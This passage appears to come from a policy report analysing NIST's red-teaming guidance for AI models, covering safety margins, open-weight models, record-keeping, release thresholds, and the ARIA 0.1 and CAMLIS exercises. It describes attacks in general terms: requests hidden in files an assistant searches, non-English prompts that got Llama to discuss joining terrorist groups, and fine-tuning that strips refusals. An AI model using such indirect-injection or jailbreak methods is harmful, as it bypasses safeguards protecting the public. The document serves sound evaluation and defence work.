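Leaving out how long the result stays valid was a mistake. A red team that fails in January has tested the model against the methods known in January, and a customer reading the result in December cannot tell whether the developer still stands by it. Any expiry date would be partly a guess, but a developer that had to state one would also have to plan for what happens after it.

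### The margin of safety

Both drafts suggest leaving a margin of safety because a test is likely to miss something, just as engineers build a bridge to carry more than the heaviest traffic they expect. But the drafts define the margin differently.

In the first draft, the margin is the gap between the estimated risk at release and the most risk the organisation will tolerate. Suppose a developer's limit is 10 on an invented scale. An estimate of 9 is within the limit but leaves almost no margin, while an estimate of 4 leaves a comfortable one.

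In the second draft, the margin is the gap between the estimated risk and the risk the model will present in use. A developer that measures a risk of 4 might assume the real figure could be as high as 8, because attackers will have more time and knowledge than its red team had. It would then compare 8 with its limit of 10. The new definition is closer to the reason for having a margin, since it makes the developer consider how wrong its test could be. The old one is easier to check because the developer sets and records its own limit, while nobody can observe the real risk in advance.

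Both drafts advise a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain, and both mention that attackers will keep learning to misuse a model and bypass its safeguards. Neither suggests how large the margin should be. For the team with 300 failures, a cautious developer would at least plan for a 1% success rate per attempt instead of zero, and then work out how many attempts its monitoring would allow. The margin would have to be larger if the team was weaker than the attacker, if the proxy task was doubtful, or if the result was a year old.

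A safety margin can't make up for a bad test, though. Doubling an estimate is reasonable if the developer thinks it may be half the true value, but pointless if the red team lacked the skill to succeed and the estimate could be off by a factor of a hundred.

### Models that anyone can download

The argument changes most for open-weight models, because publishing the weights gives attackers the highest level of access from the day of release. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) told the US government that monitoring is not feasible for such models because people can run them on their own computers. It added that others had already shown that refusal training can be removed cheaply.

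A red team that attacks the refusals of an open-weight model is therefore testing a safeguard that an attacker can remove. The relevant question is what the model can do after a capable person has retrained it for harm. In 2025 OpenAI tried to answer this for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It maliciously fine-tuned the model to see whether it would reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

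METR (2025) reviewed the method. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain, and METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether releasing the weights was wise. Within those limits, the method is the right kind of test for an open-weight model because the testers act as an attacker with every advantage. Their failure is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, a limitation that attackers cannot switch off as they could a filter.

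Evidence that an open-weight model is safe has to hold up for much longer than evidence about a hosted product. An attacker who has the weights can make unlimited attempts in private, with no account to lose, and can try again years later with better tools and training methods. The developer cannot correct the copies people already have. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers consider releasing a model through an API first, to learn about its effects before publishing the weights. It also lists training methods that make safeguards harder to remove, though a developer would need to show that these methods work against someone with plenty of time.

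The first draft's stated period for red-team results would have been especially useful here, and for an open-weight model that period would have to be very long. The draft's instruction, under capability measurement, to assess what a threat actor could do with the weights and the ability to connect the model to other tools would have been especially useful too. The second draft lists weights under red teaming as one of several levels of access to consider.

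Marginal risk can still favour release even if the red team succeeds. If equally capable models are already free to download, publishing another adds little for an attacker to use. But this argument relies on what other companies have already released, and depends very little on the developer's own red-team result.

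## Recording the results and acting on them

Judging whether a red team was strong enough, or its task easy enough, requires a record of what it did. The record also has to reach someone who can delay the release. NIST advises on both steps in the Profile and the misuse-risk drafts. Its advice on when to hold back a release softened noticeably between July 2024 and January 2025.

### Records in the Profile

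Four of the Profile's suggested actions cover most of what an organisation would need to keep from a red-team exercise.

MS-2.8-002 calls for documenting the instructions that red-teamers receive. Different instructions can change the results, as they did in the simulations by Feffer, Qian and colleagues. If two exercises a year apart give different results, anyone who has both sets of instructions can check whether the testers were looking for the same thing.

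GV-1.5-003 recommends a retention policy that preserves the history of an organisation's testing. NIST does not suggest how long to keep the records. They should probably last at least as long as the system, because MS-2.5-006 calls for organisations to revisit their original reasons for judging a system safe to deploy. A supplier that deleted its red-team reports after a year could not carry out that review in the third year.

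Under MS-1.1-009, an organisation should record any risk it cannot quantify and explain why, for example because the technology to measure it does not exist or the test would cost too much. A red team for the lab assistant might have no safe way to test whether a beginner could carry out dangerous instructions in a real laboratory. NIST adds that unmeasured risks should count as part of marginal risk, which guards against treating them as zero.

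Under MS-2.3-003, the results of pre-release testing should go to people such as those with the authority to approve the release. The action does not specify what they should receive, so a product manager could comply by reducing a forty-page report to one reassuring slide. The testers' own report should therefore accompany any summary.

### The two documentation lists

Practice 4.2 has its own list of records in each draft of NIST AI 800-1.

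| Item | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risks the exercise addresses | Not listed | Listed |
| The red team's goal | Listed | Listed |
| The team's make-up, expertise, resources and time | Listed | Listed |
| Level of access | Results for each level | The level the team had |
| Results | Broken down by level of access | A high-level summary, including how far the team succeeded |
| Strategies the team tried | Summary listed | Not listed |
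| The team's own reading of the outcome | Not listed | Listed |

Without the list of strategies, a reader cannot tell how much the attacks differed from one another, and the next red team does not know which strategies the last one tried. Losing the breakdown by access matters less, because the second draft still has developers determine the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds. A careful developer will therefore have that result and could include it under "any other relevant red-teaming characteristics", the last item on the new list.

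The shorter list also affects what other companies learn. In Practice 7.2 of the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute uses the documentation lists as the minimum level of detail for sharing information about risk management, so developers can leave out anything the lists don't include.

### A record for the lab assistant

The record below is invented and combines items from the Profile and both drafts. The laboratory supplier has hired a red team to attack its assistant before launch.

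| Entry | What the supplier writes | Where NIST lists it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A customer with little training gets instructions for making a toxic chemical | Second draft |
| Goal | Obtain complete instructions for a harmless procedure that the developer has told the model to treat as forbidden | Both drafts |
| Instructions | Attached in full; testers may use any method open to a customer | Profile, MS-2.8-002 |
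| Team | Two chemists and two security specialists from an outside firm | Both drafts |
| Time and resources | Three weeks, without automated attack software | Both drafts |
| Results by access | Developer's ordinary API: 0 successes in 140 attempts. Lab assistant: 9 in 260 | First draft |
| Strategies | Requests typed into the assistant: 0 in 200. Requests hidden in a file that it searches: 9 in 60 | First draft |
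| Summary | 9 successes in 400 attempts, or about 2% | Second draft |
| Team's reading | An attacker who thought of using files would probably succeed within a day | Second draft |
| Not measured | Whether a beginner could carry out the instructions | Profile, MS-1.1-009 |
| Sent to | The head of product, who approves the launch | Profile, MS-2.3-003 |
| Keep until | Three years after the supplier withdraws the assistant | Profile, GV-1.5-003 |

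The summary is accurate but misleading because it averages two methods that never worked with one that worked 15% of the time, and an attacker could choose to use just the third. A supplier that kept only the items listed in the second draft could lose the third method's success rate, although in this case the team's own interpretation of the results would still hint at it.

### What to publish and what to keep private

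The two drafts differ on who the records are for. In the first, the U.S. AI Safety Institute described documentation as information a developer could share with the public or selected parties. In the second, it added internal record-keeping as a purpose and, under Practice 6.3, one item specifically for internal use. That item is a summary of possible weaknesses in the developer's tests, safeguards and risk management, along with any errors the developer has found in its past disclosures. Staff will probably write more frankly in a document the company does not plan to publish, but outsiders then have to trust the company to act on it.

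Under Practice 7.1, developers should regularly publish transparency reports that describe the methods and results of their evaluations in as much detail as they can give without endangering the public. The reports should also describe their safeguards, as far as possible without making them useless, and list the steps that companies building on the model should take against misuse. The supplier might have learned from such a report to test its file search.

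Practice 7.2 covers sharing more detailed information with a smaller audience, such as other developers and companies that use the model. A footnote in the second draft advises developers to weigh the benefits of openness against the risk of exposing sensitive details. For the most sensitive records, NIST mentions sharing only with national security authorities.

The file weakness shows why this is difficult. If the supplier publishes the method before fixing the weakness, anyone can use it. Publishing the method after the fix could still help people attack other companies' assistants that search files in the same way. But those companies can't protect their customers from a method they have never heard of. The supplier could tell them and the model's developer privately, then publish the result without the wording of the attacks.

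Most of the record would be of little use to an attacker. Knowing that four people worked for three weeks, or that the head of product approved the launch, does not help anyone get past a filter. Secrecy is a good reason to remove only a row or two from the table before publication.

*Organization Matters*, the interview study of red-teamers, notes that firms also have strong incentives not to disclose results that could damage their reputation. A company that decides for itself which details are too dangerous to share can withhold embarrassing ones by claiming they are dangerous.

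The first draft had a partial remedy. Its Practice 7.2 was meant "to promote accountability", and the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to make sure that the recipients were effectively independent of the people developing and releasing the model and had some power to hold the developer to account, such as the ability to disclose failures of risk management publicly. In the second draft, the purpose is "to advance the science of AI safety", and the independent recipients are gone. This is the most serious loss in the advice on disclosure, because an outsider who could read the whole record could at least confirm that the missing rows protect the public rather than the company.

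### From finding to decision in the Profile

In Appendix A of the Profile, NIST advises organisations to analyse red-team results further before using them to make decisions, but it does not describe the analysis. For the file weakness, the supplier could ask a chemist who was not on the red team to check the nine successful answers. If she found that three contained errors that would make the procedure fail, six successes would remain in 60 attempts, or 10%.

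With 60 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 20%, even if the attempts were independent. MS-2.13-001 recommends estimating and documenting this kind of statistical variance. The supplier should not tell its managers that files defeat the safeguards "10% of the time" as if that figure were exact.

The next step is to compare the result with a threshold. GV-1.3-002 recommends setting minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria and reviewing them as part of the "go" or "no-go" decision on release. If the supplier requires that attacks succeed less than 2% of the time, the assistant passes on the total, with six successes in 400 attempts (1.5%), but fails badly on files alone.

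The supplier has to choose which figure counts before the red team starts, because afterwards everyone will know which choice allows the launch. GV-1.3-002 does not specify when to set the threshold, but for highly capable models, GV-1.3-003 recommends having a test plan and a response policy for weapons and cyber abilities before development begins.

The supplier's next step depends on its risk tolerance. Under MG-1.3-001, an organisation should mitigate, transfer or avoid any risk that exceeds its tolerance. The supplier could mitigate this one by scanning files before the model reads them, or avoid it by launching without file search. It could also transfer the risk, perhaps through insurance, but that would protect only its finances, not people's health. If the risk is within its tolerance, the supplier should document the trade-offs behind the decision, and NIST suggests considering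 a staged release.

Under MS-4.2-005, the organisation then verifies and documents that the results of red teaming and other feedback exercises were used in its decisions on design, release, monitoring and withdrawal. This is one of the Profile's most useful actions for an auditor, who could start from the nine successes and trace what the supplier changed because of them. MS-2.7-006 adds a measure of the rate at which an organisation carries out the recommendations from its security checks. This rate can make a company look better than it should, because a supplier that fixes nine trivial faults and ignores the file weakness has carried out 90% of its recommendations.

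GV-1.3-007 recommends a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Examples of what might be unacceptable in GV-1.3-006 include severe harm that is already happening and large-scale harm that could happen. A weakness that exposes a harmless procedure would not meet that description by itself, but it could if the same trick also produced working instructions for a nerve agent. The plan is most useful if it names the person who can stop a launch, because a company that waits until a crisis to choose someone may find that nobody is willing to take the role.

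None of the Profile's actions specifically calls for another red-team exercise after a fix. MG-1.3-002 recommends monitoring how well risk controls work and lists red teaming as one way to do so, but the supplier could follow that recommendation and still install its file scanner, launch the assistant and not test the scanner until months later.

### The same finding in the second draft

The second draft is better on this point because Practices 5.1 to 5.3 cover the time between a fix and a release. Practice 5.1 is to add safeguards in proportion to the risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises the supplier, which writes its own file scanner, to have evidence that the scanner works before relying on it.

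Practice 5.2 is to estimate the residual risk. A developer that has added safeguards in response to a problem should "consider" repeating the red-team exercise with them in place. This advice is weak when read alone, but together with Practice 5.1 it leaves the supplier little choice but to repeat the exercise, because there is no evidence that a new scanner works until someone has attacked it. The institute also accepts evidence from similar models already in use, but this would be weak evidence for a scanner that the supplier wrote for its own product.

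How the supplier repeats the test makes a large difference. Suppose the red team tries the same 60 files again and every attack fails. The supplier's engineers had those files when they wrote the scanner, so this shows only that they fixed the examples they knew about. The team then gets another week to invent new attacks. It splits the request between two files that each look harmless alone, and four of 100 attempts succeed.

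Four per cent is better than 10%, and the new method took experts longer to find. But residual risk also depends on who can use the assistant, so the 4% figure alone doesn't measure it. NIST advises developers to consider how many people a release would reach and what access they would have. Offering the assistant to 40 university laboratories with named accounts is much less risky than offering it to anyone with a credit card, even though the scanner fails equally often in both cases.

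Under Practice 5.3, the supplier decides whether to modify or delay the release if it cannot manage the risk adequately. The institute suggests considering whether more safeguards are feasible, whether more time would give a more reliable estimate, and whether a limited release would be more appropriate. It also suggests gathering evidence from real use in ways that carry little risk of misuse, and leaving a margin of safety for what the tests missed.

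A sensible decision would be to launch for the 40 laboratories without file search, watch for attempted misuse, and add file search after the scanner has withstood another round of attacks. The supplier would then record its basis for deciding that it had managed the risk adequately and that the risk was within its tolerances.

The supplier would make a better decision by using both documents. The Profile would have it set a threshold and send the results to the person who approves the launch, and the second draft would have it consider attacking the fix before relying on it.

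### How the wording softened

The steps in Objective 5 are similar in both drafts, but the institute changed what a developer should do when the answer is bad.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Practice 2.1 | "Identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable" | Match expected capabilities to "appropriate risk mitigations" |
| Practice 5.3 | "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" | "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments" |
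| If the developer cannot manage the risk adequately | Consider modifying, delaying or cancelling the release | Consider modifying or delaying it |
| Before relying on safeguards | Establish "reliable evidence" that they work | Establish "evidence" that they work |
| If no practical safeguard is enough | Change the development plan or do not develop the model | Change the development plan, including delaying development if necessary |

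The most important word removed from the first draft is "only", which made adequate management of the risk a condition of release. Under the second draft's wording of Practice 5.3, a developer could conclude that it had not managed the risk adequately, consider a delay, decide against it and release the model.

The change to Practice 2.1 also makes developers' decisions harder to check. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to set and record a threshold for each threat profile (its term for a particular attacker, goal and way of using the model). An outsider could compare a red-team result with the relevant threshold. In the second draft, developers consider risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances", and the documentation list for that practice no longer includes the tolerances. A company could describe its tolerance so generally that no result would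 exceed it.

Some of the firmer advice remains. The documentation list for Practice 5.3 still includes the basis for deciding that the risk was adequately managed, so a developer that released a model without managing the risk would have a gap in its records. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also added a useful recommendation to Practice 2.1 that developers identify evidence to justify the safeguards they plan to use.

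The institute kept its strictest wording for unauthorised access. A developer that relies on keeping a model confidential should develop it "only" when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of a break-in. If that risk rises, the developer should adjust or halt development until the risk is under control. The same logic applies to a model whose safeguards a red team has just defeated, since a criminal who can get around the safeguards has less need to steal the model. Firm wording about theft may have been easier to keep because developers already have a commercial reason to protect their models.

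The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and other organisations that supports open AI development, commented on the first draft and later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Outside comments therefore influenced the revision, and industry requests for flexibility may explain some of the softer wording.

### Thresholds without numbers

The main objection to this advice is that developers set their own limits. NIST gives no maximum red-team success rate for release in either document. One developer could launch its assistant only if attacks succeed less than 0.1% of the time, another could accept 20%, and both could claim to follow the guidance.

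Companies could also change their limits. In both drafts, the institute advises developers to revise their limits or plans when something changes their tolerance for risk, such as an increase in expected benefits. It does not specify whose benefits count. Accepting more risk is reasonable if the public benefits, as with a model that turns out to be good at designing medicines. But a developer could also accept more risk because it expects higher profits, even if the people exposed to that risk would not share them.

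NIST's best defence for not giving numbers is that the science does not yet support them. In the Profile, NIST describes the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that test results may not carry over to real situations. It acknowledges in a footnote that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully, in which case the practices may mainly help developers make progress towards them.

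In its comments on the first draft, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) asked the institute to recognise the limits of measuring misuse risk and to label as "aspirational" any practice it could not give technical guidance on.

The defence is convincing as an argument against setting one limit for every model. The supplier's 4% is the success rate of one team using one trick on a harmless procedure, and nobody knows how to convert it into the probability of a poisoning. The same 4% would be far more worrying for an open-weight model than for a closely monitored service. A universal limit of, say, 1% would look precise, but the risk it allowed would vary from model to model.

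A numerical pass mark could also narrow the testing. If NIST published one for a single kind of attack, some developers would probably stop looking once they had reached it. One expert in *Organization Matters* described testing a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, with prompts that checked whether it would repeat them. *Organization Matters* found that such exercises tend to cover the harms that regulators recognise and leave others unexamined.

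But immature science does not justify dropping the advice that developers set their own limit. A company can commit to one in advance without knowing the exact probability of harm. The supplier could decide not to launch if any tester gets a complete forbidden procedure by a method open to ordinary customers. That rule contains no percentage, and under it the red team's nine successes would clearly rule out a launch. Some developers already use broadly similar thresholds, such as the "High" capability level OpenAI used when testing its open-weight model.

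NIST could also have given rules for setting thresholds without choosing any numbers. It could have advised developers to write the threshold down before testing starts, name the person who can change it, and record each change with the reason. These steps don't require better measurement, and they would make it much harder for a company to raise its threshold after a bad result and claim it had always accepted that much risk.

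### What companies do with the findings

Written procedures are of little use if managers do not want to hear the results. *Organization Matters* has some of the most direct evidence on this, from interviews with 17 people in China who carried out red teaming or worked closely with it. They included technology company employees, outside contractors and university researchers.

Eleven participants said red teaming started after the software was finished, and four said it started just before release. A serious finding that late could lead to expensive changes and a missed deadline, so the people who had to act on it had a reason to resist.

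One contractor said that by the fifth day of an exercise, the boss was hinting that the testers should let the defenders, or "blue team", win to avoid trouble later. Another described breaking into weather prediction software and pausing the sensors connected to its AI system. Managers were at first amused by the fake disasters the testers had generated and thought of using them for publicity on social media, but later became furious and ordered the testers to stop. According to the tester, the defenders had no way to fix the flaw because it was part of the system's architecture.

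The testers often had little power to object. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. In another, the red team was four part-time interns. The Profile recommends sending results to the person who can approve a release, but this does not help much if that person also decides whether the testers keep their jobs.

An engineer at an online shopping company said its safety standard was to be no worse than the second least compliant company in the industry, because regulators would probably go after somebody else. This is close to the worst case for thresholds that companies set themselves, since the limit depends on how careless their competitors are.

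The study is small and does not show how common such behaviour is. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming, all worked in China, and their employers had no chance to respond. Large American developers may handle findings better. Participants also described companies where the process worked. One tester wrote up the results of simulated attacks and sent suggested improvements to the relevant departments, and a team testing an AI therapy system arranged for human counsellors to follow up with users in distress.

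Still, any company with a launch date is likely to feel some of the pressures these people described, which makes the softer wording of the second draft harder to defend. A red-teamer whose manager wants to ignore a finding can do much more with a rule that the company will only release a model after managing the risk than with advice to adopt an appropriate strategy. In both drafts, the institute does recommend formal procedures for handling employees' and contractors' concerns, which might help her if someone other than her manager runs them.

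The study recommends red teaming throughout development, while changes are still easy to make. The second draft recommends this timing for capability evaluations but does not repeat it for red teaming safeguards. The supplier could have attacked a prototype of its file search months before launch and changed the design before promising the feature to customers.

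## Two government exercises that put the approach to use

In the autumn of 2024, people attacked real AI systems in two exercises that drew on the Profile's list of risks. ARIA 0.1, the pilot of a NIST programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, tested systems with fixed prompts, red teaming and ordinary use. The other was a red-teaming event at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, recruited red-teamers for both. NIST published its report on ARIA 0.1 in November 2025. Three months earlier, WIRED had reported that the CAMLIS report was finished but unpublished.

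### Spoilers, recipes and travel plans

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the ARIA 0.1 pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The programme's lead told AFCEA, an association for defence communications specialists, that NIST had selected the pilot's risks from the Profile. Each scenario used a harmless task to represent something more serious, so nobody had to extract weapons instructions.

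| Scenario | What red-teamers tried to make the chatbot do | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Reveal a plot twist | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that breaks the user's dietary rules | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | State false travel information with confidence | Confabulation |

Every scenario had a guardrail, a rule about what the chatbot may tell the user and what it must withhold. NIST (2025) counts the guardrail as broken if the chatbot releases something prohibited or withholds something permitted. A TV assistant that refused to discuss *Friends* at all would fail. This criterion is sensible because a system could otherwise pass by refusing everything. A red team working from Practice 4.2 would have no reason to report a refusal like the TV assistant's.

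NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, an engineer ran a short script of fixed prompts. For Pathfinder, the engineer asked how to get from Gaithersburg to Baltimore's Inner Harbor by public transport, then how the answer would change for a friend in a wheelchair. Red-teamers could write any prompts they liked to try to break the guardrail, for example by getting the chatbot to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers planned their own trip and stopped when they felt they had enough information.

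Humane Intelligence enrolled 457 people for the online red teaming, which was open to any US resident aged 18 or over. Participants attacked three language models in September and October 2024, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, a paper by the organisers and others.

### Judging the conversations

Annotators read the conversations afterwards and answered set questions, such as whether the chatbot had broken its guardrail and whether its information was up to date. In questionnaires, field testers rated how helpful and accurate the chatbot had seemed, and red-teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the attacks took.

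Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 conversations. They often found it hard to decide whether a guardrail had failed, even when the subject was television plots or recipes. Their 741 answers to that question were 185 yes, 445 no and 111 (15%) "unable to determine". Excluding the undecided cases, they found that a guardrail had failed 29% of the time.

NIST also reports "calibrated" judgements, which usually means the annotators first agreed on how to apply a question. Of these, 49 were yes and 218 were no, so 18% found a violation. The two counts may cover different conversations, and neither is a success rate for the red team because both mix attacks with ordinary use. But they suggest that a company could easily get the wrong figure if two colleagues label its red-team results without agreeing on standards.

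### How a measurement tree works

NIST combined all these answers using measurement trees, which Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Branching Out*. A measurement tree arranges scores in layers. Each score summarises the ones below it, and a reader can trace the top score back to individual answers. NIST converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk.

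To calculate the Pathfinder application's red-team score, NIST first summarised the answers to each question across conversations. It then separately averaged the results for the annotators' questions (3.52) and the red-teamers' own questions (2.24). The mean of those two averages, 2.88, is the red-team score. The overall score is the highest of the three test scores.

| | Pathfinder application | TV Spoilers application | Meal Planner application |
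|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Readers cannot use the columns to rank the applications, because each application did a different task. The scores are for "validity and reliability" risk, which includes stilted dialogue and irrelevant information as well as broken guardrails, so 2.88 does not mean that 29% of attacks succeeded. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* explains that NIST does not define thresholds in its evaluation programmes, so even 6.30 is neither a pass nor a fail.

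Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number is often not enough to describe how well an AI system performs. The tree still produces a single number, but it also shows the numbers behind it.

### What one kind of test would have missed

Each application got its highest risk score from a different test. NIST would have scored the Pathfinder application at 0.72 and seen almost no problem if it had used only model testing. Red teaming alone would have missed the Meal Planner application's poor answers to simple scripted questions. Annotators' ratings of its basic functionality on those questions produced a risk score of 9 out of 10.

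Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the Meal Planner result. Field testers may have overlooked faults that annotators noticed, the model may respond poorly to single automated prompts, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals. More testing could distinguish between these explanations. They also warn that the high scores come from small samples.

The TV Spoilers results are the best argument for using both annotators and testers. In field tests, the score based on annotators' judgements of guardrail violations was 3.26, but the score based on testers' answers about whether they had seen spoilers was zero. Someone who hasn't watched a series may not recognise a spoiler, just as a technician may not recognise a dangerous answer from the lab assistant. A few testers could also have noticed spoilers without this showing in the summary score. Either way, the supplier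 of the lab assistant would be unwise to rely on a customer survey without having a chemist read some of the conversations.

### The limits of the pilot

The published trees cover three applications and 196 sessions, and include the perceptions of 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers. Greenberg and colleagues say the scores do not yet account for uncertainty, and present them as descriptions of each application, not as a way to rank models. They also warn that a tree's structure and the way it summarises answers may change the result.

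For the TV Spoilers application, using the median instead of the mean determined whether field testing or red teaming gave the higher score. NIST scored field testers' perceptions at 5.00, the median of five question scores (5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0). Using the mean, 3.33, would have lowered the field-test score from 4.29 to about 3.46, below the red-team score of 3.55. A reader would then have concluded that the application's main weakness was under attack and not in ordinary use.

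Taking the highest of the three test scores is cautious, because averaging could hide a serious problem that only one test revealed. But the overall score can then come from the test with the least data, as may have happened with the Meal Planner.

After testing ended, NIST chose which questions would count towards the validity score. It plans to build that step into the design in future, and is also working on ways to weight the questions and measure uncertainty. In September 2026 it published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

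A more basic problem is that results from the harmless scenarios may not predict how models handle the serious risks. Developers train models extensively to refuse requests about weapons, but a TV assistant may have only a line of instructions telling it to avoid spoilers. A red team that gets past that instruction has learned little about how the same model would protect dangerous information. The pilot did not test any of the serious risks directly, so it cannot show whether the two are related.

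### The exercise at CAMLIS

In August 2024, Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) described a competition, run by Humane Intelligence and NIST, to find flaws in AI office software. Companies could offer products that people used for work if they agreed to have them tested for a variety of problems. The organisers advertised the online red teaming as a qualifying round for the conference.

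The organisers invited the 30 highest scorers to the conference, held on 24–26 October, and divided them into two teams. The group fell between the Profile's general-public and expert types, because anyone could enter but only the most successful attackers advanced. One of the 30, who has a humanities PhD, wrote in *Red Teaming 2* that attackers could often get around the systems with ordinary language, and that developers now have to worry about people with rhetorical as well as technical skill.

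Four companies supplied the targets, which The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, a summary of WIRED's story, lists as:

- Llama, Meta's open-weight language model
- Anote, a platform for working with AI models
- Synthesia's generator of video avatars
- a security system from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco.

The red team tried to make each system misbehave in ways that matched six risk categories, and it judged how useful the categories were for red teaming. The organisers' paper lists assessing NIST AI 600-1 as one of the event's two objectives, so CAMLIS tested the Profile more directly than ARIA 0.1 did.

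### What the red team found

Participants found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder. Llama would share information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, a weakness that a red team working only in English could not have found. Testers got other systems to disclose personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks.

The Decoder reports about 40 participants, while the organisers and Synthesia both report 30 red-teamers. The higher figure may include other people at the event.

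According to Synthesia's own published account, testers made more than 40 attempts to create avatars, and its system blocked every attempt to copy a person without consent. Some testers tried to clone celebrities, and others supplied one person's face and another's voice. Testers also tried more than 75 times to produce videos that broke the company's content policies, and succeeded once. That video made a confusing medical claim about sunlight and cancer, using a script a tester had written with ChatGPT.

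Synthesia has an interest in this version, and its numbers are small. The 40 attempts may include avatars that testers legitimately made of themselves. Even if all 40 were blocked attacks, the true success rate could still be about 7% per attempt, by the calculation used earlier for 300 failures. But if the company's account is accurate and the organisers counted in a similar way, nearly all of the 139 methods must have worked on the other three products.

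The total also can't be converted into a success rate without the number of attempts, and it could include both trivial tricks and serious ones. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof" of bad behaviour, not a measurement of it. The 139 methods are useful as existence proofs because a developer can fix each one. They cannot show that these products were less safe than others, or that another red team would have found fewer weaknesses.

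### Categories that were hard to apply

The Decoder reports that some of the Profile's categories were too vaguely defined to be useful in practice, but does not name them. Synthesia's account suggests where the difficulty could lie, although the company does not complain about it.

The exercise classed deepfakes made without consent under human-AI configuration, the Profile's category for poor interactions between people and systems. A deepfake of a politician seems to fit better under information integrity, and a sexual one under obscene, degrading or abusive content. The exercise also put all tests of Synthesia's content policies under information integrity, including those on graphic violence and identity-based hate, though the Profile has a separate category for violent and hateful content.

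The sunlight video could fall into two categories, because ChatGPT's false claim is a confabulation and Synthesia's failure to block the video is a problem of information integrity. A company can fix the fault without deciding which label is right. But two red teams that sort such cases differently will report different totals for each category, and a manager who uses those totals to set priorities could spend money on the wrong problem.

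### Why the report did not appear

The Decoder gives several explanations from WIRED's story, and most of them come from people it does not name:

- Several people familiar with the matter said that the findings stayed private to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration.
- A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to past political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco.
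- One participant suspected that opposition to work on diversity, equity and inclusion was the reason.
- Another theory, which The Decoder does not attribute to anyone, is that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction made with AI.

NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. The explanation about the incoming administration has the most support, but it depends on anonymous accounts, and the former employee's remark suggests that the difficulty began before the election. NIST published the ARIA 0.1 report under Trump, so the change of government did not stop all its work on red teaming. That report is about recipes and TV plots, though, and it does not name the three applications it scores. A report on terrorism and leaked personal data in named companies' products would have been much more awkward to release.

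The organisers presented *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* at CAMLIS in October 2025. The paper explains how the event worked and refers to "scientifically significant results", but gives no count of failures and no verdict on individual categories. It calls the government partner "undisclosed", although Axios and Synthesia had both named NIST a year earlier.

### How usable the Profile proved to be

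Both exercises suggest that the Profile is a reasonable source of red-team topics, but an organisation has to design the test itself. For ARIA 0.1, NIST had to write scenarios, define what each chatbot could and could not reveal, instruct the testers and give annotators questions to answer. The supplier of the lab assistant would have to do similar work. A red team can test "data privacy" only after the supplier has written down which files each customer may see and what the assistant should still tell them.

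This is a lot to ask of a small company without NIST's specialists and testing platform. The organisers argue that public exercises could help smaller developers that cannot afford a red team. That is plausible for products like those at CAMLIS, but four companies are too few to show how many would volunteer, particularly if they expected the results to become public.

Neither exercise was an independent check on the Profile. Reva Schwartz, one of the Profile's authors, also helped design ARIA and co-wrote the organisers' paper. The organisers began the public exercises wanting to address a criticism that popular lists of AI risks are too general to use, so they may have been especially alert to vague categories. A fairer trial would have three similar red teams test the same product, one using the Profile's categories, another using a different list and the third using no list. Without that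 comparison, nobody can tell whether the Profile helped people find the 139 methods or whether skilled attackers would have found them anyway.

The exercises also did not test most of the Profile's advice. They were about finding and classifying failures, while many of the suggested actions are about who sees the results and what the organisation does next. Synthesia says it sent the sunlight video to its moderation and engineering teams, which is the kind of response the Profile recommends, but does not say whether anyone attacked the system again after a fix.

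## What developers and civil society told NIST

NIST asked for public comments four times while preparing the two documents. The first request, in December 2023, covered red teaming among many other subjects. NIST's list of responses has 242 entries, most of them dated 2 February 2024, the deadline. Respondents included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Greenpeace USA, National Nurses United, the Cleveland Clinic and, in a joint letter, 20 US states.

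NIST posted the draft Profile on 29 April 2024 and took comments on it and three other drafts until 2 June (NIST, 2024). NIST's list of comments on the draft Profile has 82 entries. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta commented again, but Anthropic and Google are not on the list. NIST cut the number of suggested actions from more than 400 in the April draft to 212 in the final version. The shorter list is easier to use, but readers cannot tell from the cut whose comments NIST followed.

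The last two rounds of comment, on the drafts of NIST AI 800-1, closed on 9 September 2024 and 15 March 2025. They produced the sharpest arguments because the first draft included guidance on when developers should hold back a model.

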